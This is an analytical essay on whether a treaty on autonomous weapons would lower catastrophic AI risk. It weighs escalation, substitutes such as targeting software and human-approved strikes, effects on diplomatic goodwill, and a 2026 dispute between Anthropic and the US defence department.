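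A small increase in the chance of a large war can outweigh the soldiers' lives that autonomous weapons save. Suppose a war would kill 50,000 soldiers and autonomous weapons would save them all. Aguirre estimates that a large nuclear war would kill 1 to 7 billion people in its first year. Even at the low end, the weapons would cause more expected deaths than they prevented if they raised the chance of nuclear war by more than 1 in 20,000, and the offset share would be above 1.

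The same arithmetic would be a reason to oppose body armour if it made governments that much more willing to fight. The argument therefore depends on whether autonomous weapons raise the chance of nuclear war, and no experiment can measure a change of 1 in 20,000.

Research on remotely piloted drones gives some idea of the direction of the effect. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) used survey experiments with Americans to test whether drones make people readier to support force. Drones had important effects on support, but did not simply increase it in every situation. Public opinion is also only one restraint on a government's use of force.

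In *Wargame of Drones*, Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) had national security professionals play through a crisis in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. His results support the idea that leaders who have lost only a machine can respond less forcefully, which he calls "remote-controlled restraint". Drones might therefore lead to more small clashes while making each one less likely to escalate.

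Both studies concern remotely controlled machines, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would not restrict. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that human-piloted swarms would give the United States most of the same advantages, except when an enemy can block the signal. If the safety of their own soldiers tempts governments to fight, banning autonomy would remove only part of the temptation.

Autonomous weapons pose a separate danger when they face each other. Commanders want predictable weapons, but an enemy can exploit predictability, so each side has reason to make its own weapons less predictable. Each side also wants its weapons to react faster than the other's. A battle could then escalate before anyone can intervene. Lin-Greenberg's players showed restraint because they had time to decide what a lost drone was worth, and commanders in such a battle would not have that time. This seems the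 strongest reason to think that a treaty on autonomous weapons would lower catastrophic risk, even if remotely piloted drones stayed legal.

### What could armies do instead?

The easiest substitute for an autonomous weapon is the same weapon with a person approving each strike. Ben described someone in an office who presses "confirm" every time without really understanding the system's choices. Under the draft's definition, that person's intervention could be enough to exempt the weapon from the treaty.

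The draft would require states to reduce automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine suggests, but only for autonomous weapons. The bias may be worse in systems that rely on a hurried officer to catch their mistakes. If the officer approves nearly everything, the treaty would change the formal procedure but leave the danger about the same. A treaty could require that officers have enough time and information to make a real decision, though inspectors would find that much harder to check than whether a system has an approval button.

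Software that recommends targets is another close substitute for autonomous weapons, and armies already use AI widely for this work. Stop Killer Robots mentions reports that link military AI more broadly to serious harm to civilians in Iran and Gaza. Because the use of AI for targeting began growing without a treaty, further growth after one would be weak evidence of displacement. Multiple warheads were similarly already spreading before the 1972 limit on missile launchers.

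Maas and colleagues consider nuclear escalation involving AI a greater catastrophic risk than drone swarms. They describe six ways in which AI in or around nuclear forces, or directed against them, could make escalation more likely. For example, an AI system might misread a warning signal or help an enemy find hidden missiles.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would leave most of this danger unaddressed, but it wouldn't necessarily increase it. A ministry that can't buy autonomous drones has no obvious reason to put AI into its nuclear warning system, which does a different job. It could use the money or engineers it saved for that system, but it could also use them for anything else. Cyberattacks are a closer substitute for drones, since they can disable an air defence system that drones would otherwise attack.

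Governments have discussed the nuclear danger separately. In late 2025, 118 states supported a UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, and nine, including Russia, France and Israel, opposed it, according to the United Nations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024. The United States objected that the resolution could lead towards "a global governance" regime. These votes suggest that the main obstacle to wider rules is opposition from military powers, which a narrow treaty would neither create nor remove.

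### Would a treaty use up goodwill?

Ben worried more that a weapons treaty would achieve little and "spend all the goodwill" countries and companies had for global rules on AI. Aguirre doubted that goodwill is in fixed supply. He expected agreements to create precedents and procedures that make further agreements easier. But he allowed that treaty-making might be more like lawmaking, where a party has limited political capital, and said that if governments had to choose, a treaty on powerful AI would clearly matter more.

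The weapons talks have at least taken little of diplomats' time so far. The experts met formally for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026, plus informal consultations. In the same period, the EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect and California passed its law. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, note that American and Chinese officials also returned to talks on AI in May 2026. The weapons talks evidently haven't stopped other work on AI, although they could have slowed it.

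Ben later explained that he meant goodwill between regulators and the people they regulate. He argued that if governments impose a pointless and costly rule on military AI, companies will expect more such rules and resist the next one, even if it is good.

Another commenter, Oliver, argued that new regulation can do harm outside its own domain by slowing economic growth, reducing trust between scientists and policymakers, giving autocratic governments openings to abuse the rules, and confusing everyone who works on AI. He thought the Future of Life Institute had called for legislation without saying what its limits should be or when it would do more harm than good. Since the same people work on weapons and on wider AI safety, a bad proposal on weapons could lose them trust they need later.

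Aguirre answered that arms control differs from regulating an industry because it mainly stops militaries from making or buying a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention left biotechnology companies healthy, and arguably better off than if people had associated them with horrifying weapons. He also argued that armies will have some policy on autonomous weapons with or without a treaty, and that some restraints make sense for one country only if others accept them too.

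Oliver was not persuaded. He thought treaties and domestic laws fail in similar ways, because both must be simple enough to work between parties who don't trust each other. They also disagreed about the Outer Space Treaty, which Oliver blamed for making it hard to own and develop property in space. A third commenter replied that governments could have updated the 1967 treaty, and Oliver answered that everyone knows they rarely do.

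Oliver's objection is a good reason to write a treaty carefully, but it applies to any badly written rule, broad or narrow. A vague rule on all of AI would probably confuse more companies than a vague rule on weapons. The cost to AI companies should be small if the treaty covers only finished weapons, and larger if governments try to control the navigation software that civilian drones also use.

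### How would states and companies respond?

Risk compensation in the strict sense is unlikely. A treaty that nobody verifies would not make generals feel much safer, and those who distrust their rivals may not feel safer at all. AI companies would have even less reason to compensate, since autonomous weapons were never holding back their next model. A company that lost military revenue might build more capable civilian models to replace it, but it would usually want civilian customers anyway.

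Displacement is much more plausible. Defence ministries would still want to strike quickly and cheaply, and their weapons buyers would look for systems just outside the treaty's definition. Companies would adapt to that demand. A developer that could no longer sell a model for autonomous targeting might sell it, perhaps with few changes, for analysing intelligence or proposing targets. Whether this raised catastrophic risk would depend on how much control human operators really kept.

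Free-riding on safety would come mainly from the companies that develop the underlying AI. The draft asks states to test weapons and review whether their use is lawful, so these companies could leave military testing to others, as in the backfiring model. But a defence ministry is a powerful customer and can demand a developer's test results. States could also free-ride on each other, for instance by leaving research on making AI controllable to a richer ally.

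If work on autonomous weapons crowded out support for wider rules on AI, it would do so through legislators and diplomats, even without a finished treaty. A government can already answer demands for action by pointing to the experts' work, which runs until 2028. Russia's delegate said in September that taking autonomous weapons to any other forum would be "counterproductive". A government could use the same reply against wider rules on AI.

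How much this matters depends on what the treaty achieves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict treaty would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, and that strong rules on general-purpose models would cut it by 5 points. The treaty would do net harm only if it made those rules more than 10 percentage points less likely. A weak treaty that cut the chance by just 0.05 points would do net harm if it made the rules more than 1 point less likely. A 1-point drop in the likelihood of strong rules is easier to imagine than a 10-point drop, which seems unlikely because effects about that large appeared in the nudge experiments only when people chose between two policies side by side.

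A treaty on autonomous weapons could plausibly make states more careful with other kinds of AI too. Armies that learn to test AI, investigate incidents and switch systems off could apply those habits to uses the treaty doesn't cover. Governments at peace should also find it easier to cooperate on advanced AI than governments at war. Companies would benefit mainly from having a shared rule, because a firm that refuses to supply autonomous weapons would no longer lose the contract to a less careful rival.

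Kritski and Almeida think fear of autonomous weapons could build support for overseeing AI more widely, as fear of nuclear war built support for arms control. This historical analogy may apply more to the campaign for a treaty than to the treaty itself. Fear could help while the weapons are unregulated, then fade once governments announce that they have dealt with the weapons.

A strict treaty would probably lower catastrophic AI risk. Countries shifting to remotely piloted drones and targeting software would cancel part of the benefit, but those systems still leave people some time to stop an escalation. It is much less certain whether a weak agreement would raise or lower the risk.

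### Anthropic and the defence department

A dispute in early 2026 shows how hard these effects are to identify. The US defence department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to agree. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, and the next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

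Anthropic's new safety policy, which dropped the company's promise to pause training, also took effect on 24 February. In the same week, Anthropic had held firm on a narrow danger and loosened its policy on a wider one. One could read this as moral licensing, in which standing up to the Pentagon made Anthropic feel entitled to relax elsewhere, or as crowding out, in which the fight over weapons drew attention away from the pledge.

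The dates don't fit moral licensing very well. The new policy took effect two days before Amodei's public refusal, and companies usually take months to rewrite such a policy. But Anthropic's limits on weapons were older than the dispute, so the order of events that week doesn't rule out licensing.

Even if the order of events were clearer, timing alone would not prove that one caused the other. Anthropic's stated reason was that its competitors were pressing ahead, and competition would have been just as strong without a dispute over weapons. A common cause could also explain both events. A government that wanted fewer limits on AI might have pressed Anthropic to drop its restrictions on weapons while also making a promise to pause look like a greater disadvantage. The evidence covers only one company in one week, so there is no other case to compare it with.

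Dated drafts of the policy would be better evidence, because they would show whether the company had decided to drop the pledge before the dispute began. Researchers could also check whether developers without limits on weapons weakened similar promises at about the same time. If they did, the weapons dispute probably wasn't the reason the company dropped its pledge.

Amodei's explanation fits risk compensation better than the timing does. He argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and offered to work with the department to make it more reliable. If that work succeeded, his objection would weaken and the company might agree to a use it now refuses. Stafford and colleagues' model predicts that competing states would respond to partial safety improvements in the same way.

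The department asked for every lawful use, so a binding treaty that the United States had joined would have excluded some uses from its request. Anthropic would not have had to defend those limits alone, and a rival could not have won the contract by dropping them. But the December 2025 draft mostly prohibits weapons that are already unlawful, so a treaty on those terms would have settled very little of the dispute.
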